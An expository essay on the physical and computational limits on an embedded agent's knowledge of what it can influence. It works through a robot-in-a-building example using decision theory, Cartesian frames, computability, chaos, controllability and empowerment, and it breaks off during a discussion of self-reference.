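# Physical and computational limits on an embedded agent's knowledge of what it can influence

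## What an embedded agent is and what the question asks

An agent is anything that selects among actions, such as a person, a chess program or a robot. An embedded agent is inside its world, made of the same stuff and smaller than it. All real agents are embedded. The standard mathematics of rational choice, though, describes an agent that is outside its world and knows from the start which actions it has and what each would do. An embedded agent starts without that knowledge, and it is not obvious that it could ever get all of it. The question is whether it could identify everything its actions can affect. Computer science, control engineering and physics address different obstacles to this: how much the agent can store, what any algorithm can compute, how long the computation takes and how much energy it uses.

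### Outside the world and inside it

Since Leonard Savage's work of 1954, decision theorists have usually written a choice as a table. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of choosing whether to live on a boat or stay in one's home town. These available actions are the rows of her table. The columns are states of the world, conditions that matter to the choice but that the chooser cannot control. In this example, the states are that the boat is seaworthy and that it is not. Each cell gives the resulting outcome, such as life on a boat with storm damage. The chooser may have no idea which state is the true one, but she is certain which actions are available and what outcome each would have in each state.

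Before the chooser starts to think, such a table has already settled what she can influence. She can influence storm damage, since the two rows differ on it in the column where the boat is not seaworthy. She cannot influence seaworthiness, because whoever drew the table made it a column. A week of repairs may well make the boat seaworthy, but then the table is wrong, and nothing in the theory would lead the chooser to notice.

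In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call agents that stand outside their world "dualistic". Their example is Alexei, who acts on a video game only through the controller and learns about it only from the screen. The game is therefore a function from button presses to pixels. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing instead, and he can be unsure only about which game it is. He can then choose well by using arg max, which means looking up the score f(a) that each action a would earn and taking the action with the highest score.

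The same picture underlies AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every program q that could be generating its observations and rewards, gives each a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It starts out knowing far less than Thoma's chooser, because it has to learn which world it is in. But its channels of action and observation are still fixed in advance, and its computation happens outside the world it acts on. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so a world containing a second AIXI is not among the worlds the first one considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that theory that assumes the true world is in that class then no longer applies.

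Alexei's counterpart is Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of an agent like her. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and her parts are similar to the environment's parts. They warn against treating these as separate problems. For example, Emmy can modify herself because she has parts. She lacks the function f. Her decision is itself a fact about the environment, and since she takes only one action, it is not clear what it means for that action to be better than the others.

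Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, distinguish embedded agents from other agents by their capacity relative to their environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a designer can in principle enlarge the agent until its capacity exceeds the environment's. AIXI and its environment are both unbounded. They treat an embedded agent as a program running inside a larger computation, so the environment has more capacity than the agent however big the agent gets.

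### The question, and a building to ask it in

A variable is any function of the state of the world, such as whether a lamp is lit or how many people are in a room. An agent influences a variable if, in some possible circumstances, two of the agent's available actions would give the variable different values or probabilities. The full list is the set of variables that the agent can influence. The list depends on the horizon, which is how far into the future effects count. Leaving a lamp on overnight changes the electricity bill at the end of the month, so the bill is on the list if the horizon is a year but not if it is a minute.

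The question is whether an embedded agent with a finite memory, its own sensors, a stated set of actions and a stated horizon could identify the full list of what it can influence. Stating the set of actions already makes the task easier, because where there are no well-defined output channels, somebody has to decide what counts as part of an action. For example, a robot's motor warms the air whatever its arm is doing, and that warming could be counted as part of an action or left out.

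"Identify" can also mean two things. The agent might write out the whole list, or it might have a method that correctly determines whether any given variable is on it. For example, nobody can write down all the even numbers, but it is easy to check whether 3,718 is one of them.

An example is a robot in a building where a panel of switches on one wall is wired to lamps in several rooms. The building also contains a safe with a combination lock, a computer running a program that the robot knows nothing about, and the molecules of the air.

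The panel and its lamps illustrate the difficulty of time, because even a robot with the complete wiring diagram may face more switch settings than it could ever go through. The safe shows that being able to do something differs from knowing how, since the robot's arm can dial the right combination but the robot does not know which one it is. Some questions about the computer, such as whether a given keypress would ever make the program print a certain word, may be impossible for any algorithm to answer. The air illustrates the difficulties of size and energy, since it has vastly more molecules than the robot has memory cells, and keeping records about them takes energy. The robot is itself one of the objects in the building, so whatever it writes into its memory changes the building it is describing.

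### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who concludes that the robot could never know everything it can influence may have any of four claims in mind:

- The robot could not store the list.
- No algorithm could produce the list.
- No fast algorithm could produce the list.
- No affordable amount of energy would suffice to produce the list.

If no algorithm can solve a problem, none can solve it quickly or with few resources. Apart from that implication, an argument for one of these claims need not support the others.

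A robot may be unable to store a list of the variables it can influence, yet easily store a rule that describes them. Two lamps have four joint states, and a yes-or-no variable assigns a yes or a no to each state, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such variables. Ten lamps have 1,024 joint states and 2^1,024 yes-or-no variables, which is too many for any memory to store individually. But if each lamp has its own switch, a single rule covers them all, which is that the robot can influence every variable except those that have the same value in all states.

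The claim that no algorithm exists is about the method, so it would hold even for a robot with unlimited memory and time. It differs from the frame problem, the old difficulty in artificial intelligence of specifying what an action leaves unchanged without listing every case.

The robot may be too slow to find an answer even when the answer is tiny. The question "Can any setting of the switches light lamp 7?" has a one-bit answer, which the robot could easily store, but it might stop working before it finished the computation. *Embedded World-Models*, a part of Demski and Garrabrant's work that MIRI published online, describes the general situation, in which an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions and still be able to infer the consequences only very roughly. This kind of ignorance is called logical uncertainty. More observation does not remove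 it, because a robot with the wiring diagram already knows everything about the wires and still has to compute the answer.

Energy matters because even a quick method needs measurements and memory, and a physical agent eventually has to reuse its memory.

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) lists three bounds on any physically realizable agent: finite memory, a finite rate of computation that uses a finite amount of energy, and a finite channel between agent and environment. The storage claim depends on the memory bound, and the claims about speed and energy depend on the computation bound. The claim that no algorithm exists depends on none of the three, which is a good reason to treat it separately. The finite channel matters most when the robot has no wiring diagram and must learn about the building by trying things, because a large memory and a fast processor are of little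 use if the sensors let through little information.

### The technical terms

An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally sets it. Suppose the robot notices that the corridor lamp and the caretaker's radio always come on together. The robot then switches on the lamp, and the radio stays silent. This shows that the lamp does not make the radio play, which watching alone had not shown. Perhaps the caretaker's arrival explains both.

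A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every question in the class correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) recounts that David Hilbert believed all mathematical problems were solvable, and that Gödel, Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that some are not. The classic example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will ever stop. A lecture at MIT gives another example from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step by a fixed rule about their neighbours. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every starting grid with finitely many live cells and every other pattern, whether that pattern will ever appear. Individual questions in an undecidable class can still be easy (an empty grid stays empty forever), and it is a mistake to call any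 one of them undecidable in this sense.

Even some decidable problems, which are solvable in principle, would need more time and memory than the age and size of the known universe allow (Allender, Loui and Regan, *Complexity Theory*, 2012). Computer scientists classify decidable problems by how fast the time and memory needed to solve them grow with n, the length of the input.

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Working out which lamps are lit is in P when the robot knows the diagram and all the switch positions, because it only has to follow the wires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes membership in P as the field's formal criterion for what is feasible.

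NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers can be checked that quickly. Suppose the wiring to lamp 7 is as complicated as one likes. If somebody proposes a setting that lights the lamp, the robot can check it by following the wires. Finding such a setting by trying them all could take far longer, since 50 switches have about 10¹⁵ settings, which would take about 36 million years at one per second. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. "A is up, and at least one of A and B is down" has a solution, but "A is up, B is up, and at least one of them is down" has none. This is easy to see with two switches, but nobody knows a method that is always fast with thousands, or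 has proved that no such method exists.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class. The panel problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the robot and the caretaker take turns, each setting one switch, and the question is whether the robot can make sure that lamp 7 ends up lit whatever the caretaker does. A single good setting no longer proves the answer is yes, because the robot needs a reply to every move the caretaker might make, and then to every move after that. Deciding who can force a win in Go on an n × n board, under slightly modified rules for ending the game, is also PSPACE-complete. Researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones (the hardest problems within NP), but this too is unproven.

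All these labels describe how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with the size of the problem, so the robot can learn very little from them about a panel with six switches. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science applies the same reasoning to brains, arguing that if a task with n bits of input takes Xⁿ operations, no brain could plausibly do it unless n is very small.

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits. If the possible values have probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin that has landed out of sight has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. If the robot gets a clear view of the fair coin, its camera image and the coin share one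 bit of mutual information. If the image is blurred and shows the wrong side one time in ten, they share about 0.53 bits. A picture of an unrelated coin shares none. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, define what an agent has learned as the mutual information between its internal state and the hidden structure of its environment.

Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information necessarily gives off heat. Erasing here means resetting a memory cell to a standard value whatever it held before, like turning a coin heads up without looking at it. Under Landauer's bound, erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a robot operating at the bound could erase a gigabyte with about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. *Experimental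 verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012) provided the first experimental confirmation of Landauer's claim.

Takahashi and Hayashi treat the bound as a benchmark for agents that reuse their memory and return it to a standard state. An agent with an endless supply of blank memory could in principle record facts while giving off almost no heat, but blank memory is a physical resource, and someone else must have done the work of preparing it. The kT ln 2 figure also assumes a memory cell whose two states are physically alike. Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2016), in *Erasure without Work in an Asymmetric Double-Well Potential*, built a cell whose states differed and found that the average work needed to erase it could be less than kT ln 2.

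## Influencing a variable, controlling it, and knowing that one can

In ordinary speech, the robot "can affect" an air molecule, the door of a safe and a lamp, but these are different abilities. When the robot waves its arm, it changes the paths of the air molecules around it, but it cannot send a chosen molecule to a chosen corner of the room. It can dial any combination on the safe, including the right one, but it does not know which one is right. If the lamp has its own switch, the robot knows which position turns the lamp on and which turns it off.

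### Influence, control and known control

A table like Thoma's makes the differences exact. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a Cartesian frame as a set A of acts, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that gives the world a·e resulting from act a in state e. A frame is only one way of dividing the world into an agent and an environment. A corporation can be a single agent in one frame, while in another its sales department is the agent and the rest of the corporation is part of the environment. This flexibility suits embedded agents, which have no natural boundary.

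Let E contain every state compatible with what the agent knows, and let V(a·e) be the value of a variable V in the resulting world. Then:

- The agent influences V if, in some state e, two acts a and b give different values: V(a·e) ≠ V(b·e).
- The agent controls V over two or more chosen values if, in every state e and for each chosen value v, some act a gives V(a·e) = v. The act may differ from state to state.
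- The agent has known control of V over those values if, for each chosen value v, a single act gives V(a·e) = v in every state e, and the agent can identify that act.

When chance plays a part, the probabilities of the values replace the values themselves. An act can also be a plan, such as "look into the corridor and switch on the lamp if somebody is there", so better sensors give an agent more acts to choose from.

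Known control implies control, because an act that works in every state works in each one. Control implies influence, because getting two different values in the same state takes two different acts. Neither implication holds in reverse. To see that an agent can have control without known control, suppose the safe has only three possible combinations and the robot gets one attempt:

| | Combination is 1 | Combination is 2 | Combination is 3 |
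|---|---|---|---|
| Dial 1 | open | shut | shut |
| Dial 2 | shut | open | shut |
| Dial 3 | shut | shut | open |
| Leave it alone | shut | shut | shut |

Every column contains both "open" and "shut", so the robot controls the door. No row has "open" in every column, so it does not have known control. (With enough attempts, "try them all" would be such a row.)

Logicians who study ability make this distinction precise. In alternating-time temporal logic, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman set out in 2002, one can write a formula that is true when the robot has a strategy for opening the door whatever everyone else does. A strategy assigns an action to every situation. If the robot has perfect information, "dial 1 if the combination is 1, dial 2 if it is 2, dial 3 if it is 3" is a strategy that works, so the formula is true. But a robot that cannot see the combination cannot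 follow that strategy. Under imperfect information, logicians therefore require a strategy to be uniform, meaning it assigns the same action to any two situations the agent cannot tell apart.

The robot can have a uniform strategy that opens the door without knowing that it works. If the combination is 2, "always dial 2" is such a strategy, but the robot knows only that some number opens the door, not which one. To know that it can open the door, the robot needs a single uniform strategy that succeeds in every situation it considers possible.

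*Time-aware uniformization of winning strategies* (2019) gives a condition under which a player who has a winning strategy also has a uniform one. It also points to an extensive related literature on whether, and how quickly, an algorithm can determine if a uniform winning strategy exists.

These logics usually make the idealising assumption that the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, so they leave out logical uncertainty. The wiring diagram may imply that a certain setting lights lamp 7, but until the robot has worked out which setting, it is in the same position as with the safe. This is why the definition of known control above has a second clause.

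### Ensuring and preventing

Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames has its own strict definition of control. A property of the world is a set S of possible worlds, such as the worlds in which lamp 7 is lit. The agent can ensure S if some act leads, whatever the state of the environment, to a world in S, and can prevent S if some act leads, again whatever that state, to a world outside S. The controllables are the properties that the agent can both ensure and prevent. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) restates these definitions for worlds with many agents.

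In the table for the safe, the robot can prevent the door from being open by leaving the safe alone, but it cannot ensure that the door is open, so the open door is not controllable in Garrabrant's sense. His notion is closer to known control than to control because, like known control, it requires a single row that works in every column.

It is also very demanding. Suppose a lamp has its own switch but the power might fail. The robot can ensure that the lamp is dark by turning the switch down, but it can't ensure that the lamp is lit, because turning the switch up works only if there is power. It therefore no longer controls the lamp. Any lamp could lose its power, and if E contains every conceivable mishap, an agent controls almost nothing.

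One remedy is to exclude the power cut from E and say that the robot controls the lamp, assuming there is power. Another is to use probability. *Informal Safety Guarantees* defines "manageability", which requires the agent to bring about a property only with a stated certainty θ, given how the other agents behave. If we apply a similar standard to the power supply, and the power is on 999 hours in every 1,000, the robot can manage the lamp at θ = 0.99 but not at θ = 0.9999.

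### How far influence reaches

Influence without control is common in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow exponentially. When two molecules collide, a slight change in where they touch slightly changes the angle at which they bounce off. Because each molecule then travels a long way relative to its own size before it hits another, the difference in where it hits is much larger at the next collision.

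In *Indeterminism and classical mechanics*, the mathematician Alexander Givental (2026) calculates how quickly errors grow in air at room temperature. A molecule about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres across flies about 10⁻⁷ metres between collisions, so each collision multiplies an error by about 300. Givental uses a factor of 10 to be conservative, and starts with an error of 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale below which physicists think lengths have no meaning. After 25 collisions, the molecule is hitting a different molecule than it would have without the error, and after 35 the error has grown to a metre. A molecule collides about five billion times a second, so 35 collisions take about 7 nanoseconds.

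In 1978, the physicist Michael Berry estimated how many collisions it would take for the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the visible universe to make the motion of a gas on Earth unpredictable. Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards* reports his answer as 60, while Givental gives it as several dozen. Hammett, in *Chaos intro billiard balls GWH*, cites an astrophysics textbook exercise whose answer is also about 60.

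Billiard balls need fewer collisions because the disturbance that Berry considered is much closer. *Can Your Gravitational Pull Affect Your Game of Pool?* recounts his claim that nobody could predict nine successive collisions correctly without including the gravity between the ball and the player who shot it. A rough calculation makes this plausible. A 68-kilogram player standing a metre away would shift a free ball by about two billionths of a metre in one second. If each collision multiplies this error by seven, nine collisions multiply it by 40 million, to about nine centimetres, which is more than the width of a ball.

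The robot in the building hits the air directly with its arm, so it does not have to rely on gravity. The disturbance spreads at roughly the speed of sound and crosses a ten-metre room in about 0.03 seconds. Soon afterwards, almost every molecule in the room is on a different path from the one it would have taken if the arm had stayed still.

A robot can influence a variable in this way without being able to control it. Suppose the robot has only two commands, "wave" and "stay still", and the variable is whether a certain molecule will be in the left half of the room a minute from now. For about half of all starting arrangements of the molecules, the two commands put it in different halves. For about a quarter, both commands put it in the left half, so the robot cannot get it into the right half.

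A robot with thousands of different movements faces much the same problem as it did with the safe. For nearly every arrangement, some movement would send the molecule left and another would send it right, but the robot cannot tell which. If errors grow tenfold per collision, predicting each further collision requires one more decimal place of precision. Predicting a minute ahead would therefore require about 300 billion decimal places.

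The same reasoning applies well beyond one room. An agent's causal future is everything a signal from it could reach without travelling faster than light. If small differences keep growing, the agent may influence almost everything in its causal future, including which days it rains next year.

There are exceptions, such as the total electric charge of an isolated system, which no action changes. Givental points out that in some regular systems, called integrable systems, errors grow only in proportion to time, so they may stay negligible for longer than the age of the universe. Averages are also robust to small disturbances. Hammett remarks that butterflies flapping their wings cannot make it snow in New York in July, but they could shift the rain from 30 July to 28 July.

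A more serious objection is that molecules may not have exact paths. Between two collisions, an electron at the edge of the universe would move a molecule by far less than 10⁻³⁵ metres, and Givental argues that differences this small have no physical meaning. He concludes that the future paths are indefinite. If so, the robot influences the molecule only by changing the probability that it ends up on the left. After billions of collisions, that probability is very close to one half whether or not the robot waved.

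*Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics* (Berry, 2001) explains that a perfectly isolated quantum system confined to a limited region cannot stay chaotic. Berry's example is Hyperion, a moon of Saturn about the size of New York City that tumbles chaotically. If Hyperion were isolated, quantum effects would start to suppress the chaos after about 37 years. But Hyperion is not isolated, and he estimates that the impact of a single photon from the Sun is enough to undo the suppression. So real objects remain sensitive to tiny disturbances, but the disturbance an agent chooses acts alongside countless random ones.

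Whether influence extends to almost everything therefore depends on how small a difference in probability counts. If any difference counts, the claim is plausible. If the difference must exceed, say, one in a million, the robot's influence on individual molecules may end within a fraction of a second, while its influence on the lamp lasts as long as the switch stays up.

### Setting several variables at once

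An agent can control each of two variables and still be unable to set them independently. Suppose a robot operates one dimmer that feeds two lamps. It can set either lamp to any brightness, but the two are always equally bright.

Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman developed a test for this in linear systems, where the next state is x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t). The list of variables is x, and u is the input the agent chooses. The matrix A describes how the state changes without input, and the matrix B describes how the input affects it. (A no longer denotes the set of acts.) For n variables, the test uses the matrix formed by placing B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side. The rank of this matrix is the largest number of its columns such that none is a linear combination of the others. An agent that can choose its inputs freely can bring the system from any state to any other within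 n steps if and only if the rank is n.

In the example, both lamps copy the dimmer, so x₁(t+1) = u(t) and x₂(t+1) = u(t). Then A is zero and B is the column (1, 1). The columns of Kalman's matrix are (1, 1) and (0, 0), so its rank is 1 and the robot cannot set the two lamps independently. Their difference, x₁ − x₂, will be zero whatever the robot does. So the robot can control each of two variables and still be unable to influence a third variable computed from them.

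Suppose lamp 2 has an afterglow, so that half its brightness carries over to the next step and x₂(t+1) = ½x₂(t) + u(t). The columns become (1, 1) and (0, ½), and the rank is 2. Starting with both lamps dark, the robot can bring lamp 1 to 10 and lamp 2 to 30 by sending 40 and then 10, because lamp 2 keeps 20 from the first step. A single dimmer can therefore set two lamps independently if they respond differently over time. But the robot cannot hold them at these levels, because keeping lamp 1 at 10 means sending another 10, which lowers lamp 2 to 25.

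Kalman's test requires A and B, which an embedded agent may not know. It also gives only a yes or no, regardless of how large the inputs must be. If only a billionth of lamp 2's brightness carried over, the rank would still be 2, but the robot's first input would have to be 20 billion to reach the same result.

### Measuring influence in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a graded measure in 2005, which they called empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its sensor readings at a later time. The idea is to treat the world as a telephone line on which the agent sends messages to its own future sensors. The capacity of the line is the largest mutual information between actions and readings that any way of choosing the actions could achieve:

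empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here p(a) is the probability of choosing action a, and S is the later reading. If actions have no effect, the empowerment is zero bits. If the agent can reliably choose among N distinguishable states, the empowerment is log₂ N bits. If two lamps have separate switches, they have four joint states, so the robot has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If the lamps share a switch, the robot has only one bit, although it influences both lamps.

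The maximum matters because many actions may have the same effect. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one outcome and the last leads to another. If the agent used all 100 equally often, the mutual information between actions and outcomes would be less than a tenth of a bit. The capacity is one bit, which the agent can achieve by using the last action half the time.

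Empowerment can also measure partial control. Suppose the power is off at random half the time and the robot cannot tell when. Turning the switch up then lights the lamp half the time, and turning it down never does. The lit lamp is not a controllable in Garrabrant's sense, but the capacity is log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32 bits.

For the safe, the result depends on whose knowledge the calculation uses. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) defines the capacity for a given present state of the environment, which includes the combination. One number then opens the door and the others do not, so the robot has one bit of empowerment. If the calculation instead treats the combination as unknown, with 1,000 equally likely possibilities and one attempt, any number the robot dials opens the door with probability 1/1,000, and the capacity is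 only about 0.0005 bits. The first calculation, which is the usual one, measures control, and the second is closer to measuring known control. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise stresses that the way of choosing actions that attains the maximum is a device for scoring a state and does not predict what the person will do.

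The original measure is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation* uses a closed-loop version, in which each action can depend on what has happened so far. The difference can be large. Suppose a button toggles a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off. A robot that cannot see the lamp has zero bits of empowerment over it, because the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whether or not the robot presses the button. A robot that looks first has one bit of empowerment, but it needs one bit of information from its sensor to achieve this.

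Empowerment leaves out any influence that the agent cannot observe, because the channel ends at the agent's sensors. If one of the switches works a lamp in a locked room, the robot influences that lamp but gains no empowerment from it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of sensor explicit with a matrix C, which selects the parts of the state that the agent seeks to control. In a linear system, the matrix that maps the actions to the later state consists of Kalman's columns. The rank of this matrix counts the independent directions in which the agent can push the system, while empowerment measures how many bits the agent can send along those directions to a noisy sensor. If the inputs are limited in size, an afterglow of one billionth would add practically nothing to empowerment.

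Sensor resolution matters for the same reason. If the robot had a perfect sensor for every molecule in a deterministic world, any two arm movements would eventually produce different readings. Its empowerment would then be the logarithm of the number of movements it can make, even if it could do nothing useful with any of them.

### What "all variables" means

Ten lamps have 2^1,024 yes-or-no variables, or about 10³⁰⁸. In general, a world of n bits has 2^(2ⁿ). A robot that can switch lamp 1 but has no effect on the other nine still influences nearly all of the ten lamps' variables.

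The robot influences every variable except those whose value never depends on lamp 1. There are 2^512 of these exceptions, or about 10¹⁵⁴, a tiny fraction of the roughly 10³⁰⁸ variables. The robot controls a variable if flipping lamp 1 changes the variable's value in every state of the other nine lamps. There are also 2^512 of these, including whether lamps 1 and 2 match. But the robot has to see lamp 2 to make them match. If it cannot see any of the other lamps, it has known control of exactly two variables, "lamp 1 is lit" and "lamp 1 is dark".

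So an agent with one working switch can influence almost every variable, even without chaos. Most of these variables are arbitrary collections of lamp patterns with no name. Among more natural variables, the proportion is much smaller. The robot influences one of the ten variables of the form "lamp k is lit" and nine of the 45 of the form "lamps j and k match". How much of the world the robot can influence is therefore undefined until someone chooses which variables to count, and a world with continuous quantities has infinitely many to choose from.

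Cartesian frames change vocabulary with a function from detailed worlds to coarser ones. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, Amy has a sandwich or spaghetti for lunch and wears red or yellow socks. If the coarse worlds differ only in her lunch, the colour of her socks is not a variable, so nobody can be said to influence it. The choice of vocabulary also affects what counts as a single action, because Garrabrant and colleagues treat two acts as the same if they lead to the same world in every state of the environment. Flipping a switch quickly and flipping it slowly are the same act if worlds differ only in their lamps, but different acts if worlds also differ in their air molecules.

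An agent smaller than its world has to use a coarse vocabulary, but an act that is best in a coarse description may not be best in a finer one. Savage called this the problem of small worlds. For example, a robot whose vocabulary includes lamps but not fuses may turn on every lamp in a building, unaware that this will blow a fuse.

The full list is therefore well defined only given a chosen vocabulary, the stated actions and horizon, and the smallest difference that counts. One could reply that a compact rule can replace the list, as it did when each lamp had its own switch. Here the rule is "every variable whose value depends on lamp 1".

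This reply solves the storage problem in a world as regular as the panel, but it works less well where effects are irregular. Suppose the robot has a button that toggles lamp 1 for some of the 512 patterns of the other nine lamps but not for the rest, and no rule separates the two groups. Stating exactly when the button works then generally takes 512 bits, one for each pattern. With 50 lamps it would take 2⁴⁹ bits, or about 70 terabytes. Real buildings are far more regular than this, so the reply has some force, but it depends on a regularity that the robot would have to discover.

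A short rule can also be hard to apply. "Every variable that differs between two futures open to the robot" is a correct rule for any deterministic world, but it only restates the definition of influence. To find out whether pressing a key would make the unknown program print a certain word, the robot must still work out what the program does with and without the keypress. The robot therefore needs the rule, a method for checking whether a variable satisfies it, and enough knowledge of the building to carry out the check.

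## Whether an agent can contain a model of the world it is part of

To check whether a variable is on the full list, the robot needs a model of the building, which it has to store inside itself. There are two reasons to doubt that this model could be complete. First, the robot is smaller than the building. Second, the building contains the robot, so a complete model would have to include the robot's own conclusions, which can change the things they describe.

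### The argument from size

The argument has three premises:

- The agent has only finitely many distinguishable states.
- The world consists of the agent and other things that can vary while the agent stays the same, so the world has more possible states than the agent.
- To represent every possible state of the world separately, the agent needs a different state of its own for each.

It follows that at least two states of the world must share a representation. MIRI puts it this way: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Suppose a robot with three memory cells lives in a world that contains only itself and one lamp, which is either on or off. The robot has 2³ = 8 states and the world has 16. The cells' own state already takes up their whole capacity, so a robot that must represent its own memory has no cell left for the lamp.

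Dietrich and Fields (2020), in *Equivalence of the Frame and Halting Problems*, state a version of this as their No Full Access lemma. A finite observer can access only a finite part of a large, open environment. "Large" means that describing the environment takes more independent quantities than describing the observer. Their proof is that the observer can use only part of its own states for memory, so it can represent fewer components of the environment than it has itself. They also say that the observer cannot determine how large the environment is.

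The agent has to infer everything outside the part of the world it can access, and it can test those inferences only by what happens inside that part. A robot that never leaves the corridor may infer that there is a fuse box in the cellar because several lamps always fail together. But it will never discover a mistake about something in the cellar that doesn't affect the corridor.

The lemma limits what the robot can represent at one time. A robot with a small memory could still inspect every room in turn, forgetting each before the next. That may be enough if it only needs to check one variable at a time. Dietrich and Fields also assume that the environment is large and open. They accept that in a closed domain, with finitely many objects and properties, an agent can work out what an action changes by going through all of them.

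Lewandowski and colleagues derive the difference in size from how they construct the agent. They start with what they call a universal-local environment, which is universal because it can run any algorithm, and local because what happens at each place depends only on nearby places, by the same rule everywhere. Their example is the Game of Life, in which a cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours. Its state two steps ahead depends on a block of 5 × 5 cells, and a thousand steps ahead on a block of 2,001 × 2,001, or about four million cells. An agent is a finite patch of this infinite grid. The size of the patch limits what the agent can store and compute, so however large the patch is, there are sequences of inputs and outputs that the agent can never produce.

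According to the big world hypothesis, an agent in such a world may be too small to learn the best fixed solution and should therefore keep adapting an approximate one. For example, the robot might keep a list of what it can influence on its current floor and replace the list when it takes the lift. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could, but only for a goal they call interactivity. This goal rewards behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past, and an agent whose predictions never change scores zero on their working measure of it. The proof therefore does not show that a robot whose only goal is to light lamps must keep learning. In their experiments, deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, with larger networks reaching higher levels, while networks with a standard nonlinearity collapsed. But these networks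 observed only their own outputs, so the experiments provide little evidence about how a small agent copes with a large world.

### How much a kilogram of matter could hold

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the most that one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre could compute and store. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E to change from one state to a clearly different one at most 4E/h times per second, where h is Planck's constant. If all the mass counts as energy, E = mc² is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The limit on memory is the greatest entropy the kilogram could have in that volume, about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

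No robot could work near these limits, because the kilogram would be a plasma at several hundred million degrees. A solid one-kilogram robot that stored one bit per atom would hold roughly 10²⁵ bits. A room ten metres square and three metres high contains about 7 × 10²⁷ molecules of air, or about 700 for each bit, so the robot could not even record which half of the room each molecule is in.

Physics does not forbid a kilogram of matter from holding a complete description of the air in a room at one moment. Lloyd's plasma would have nearly 3,000 bits for each molecule of air in the room, and the entropy of air at room temperature is only about 33 bits per molecule.

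Predicting the air is much harder. To predict one minute ahead, the robot needs each coordinate to 300 billion decimal places, which takes about 10¹² bits. Each molecule has six coordinates, three for position and three for velocity, so describing the whole room takes about 4 × 10⁴⁰ bits, two billion times Lloyd's limit. If the molecules' paths are not defined that precisely, these digits do not exist and no amount of memory would help.

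### Small descriptions of large worlds

By the argument from size, the agent cannot have a separate representation for every state the world could be in. But the world is in only one state at a time, and that state may have a short description. A million lamps, each on or off, have 2^1,000,000 possible joint states, yet "a million lamps, all lit" describes one of them completely.

The algorithmic complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one in a million strings of n bits can be shortened by more than 20 bits. An agent can therefore hold a complete description of its world only if the world is unusually regular. Counting states cannot establish whether a particular world is regular enough.

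A world can also look irregular and still have a short description. Suppose a game of Life starts from a simple pattern and runs for a trillion steps. By then the grid may be full of complicated debris, but the rule, the starting pattern and the number of steps still describe it exactly, and the number of steps takes only 40 bits. If some of the debris were an agent, the same description would cover the agent too. The agent could hold this description in its memory and still be logically uncertain about most of what follows from it.

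It may seem that an agent's model of itself would have to contain a model of that model, and so on without end. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 shows that a program can avoid this. The trick also works in English:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

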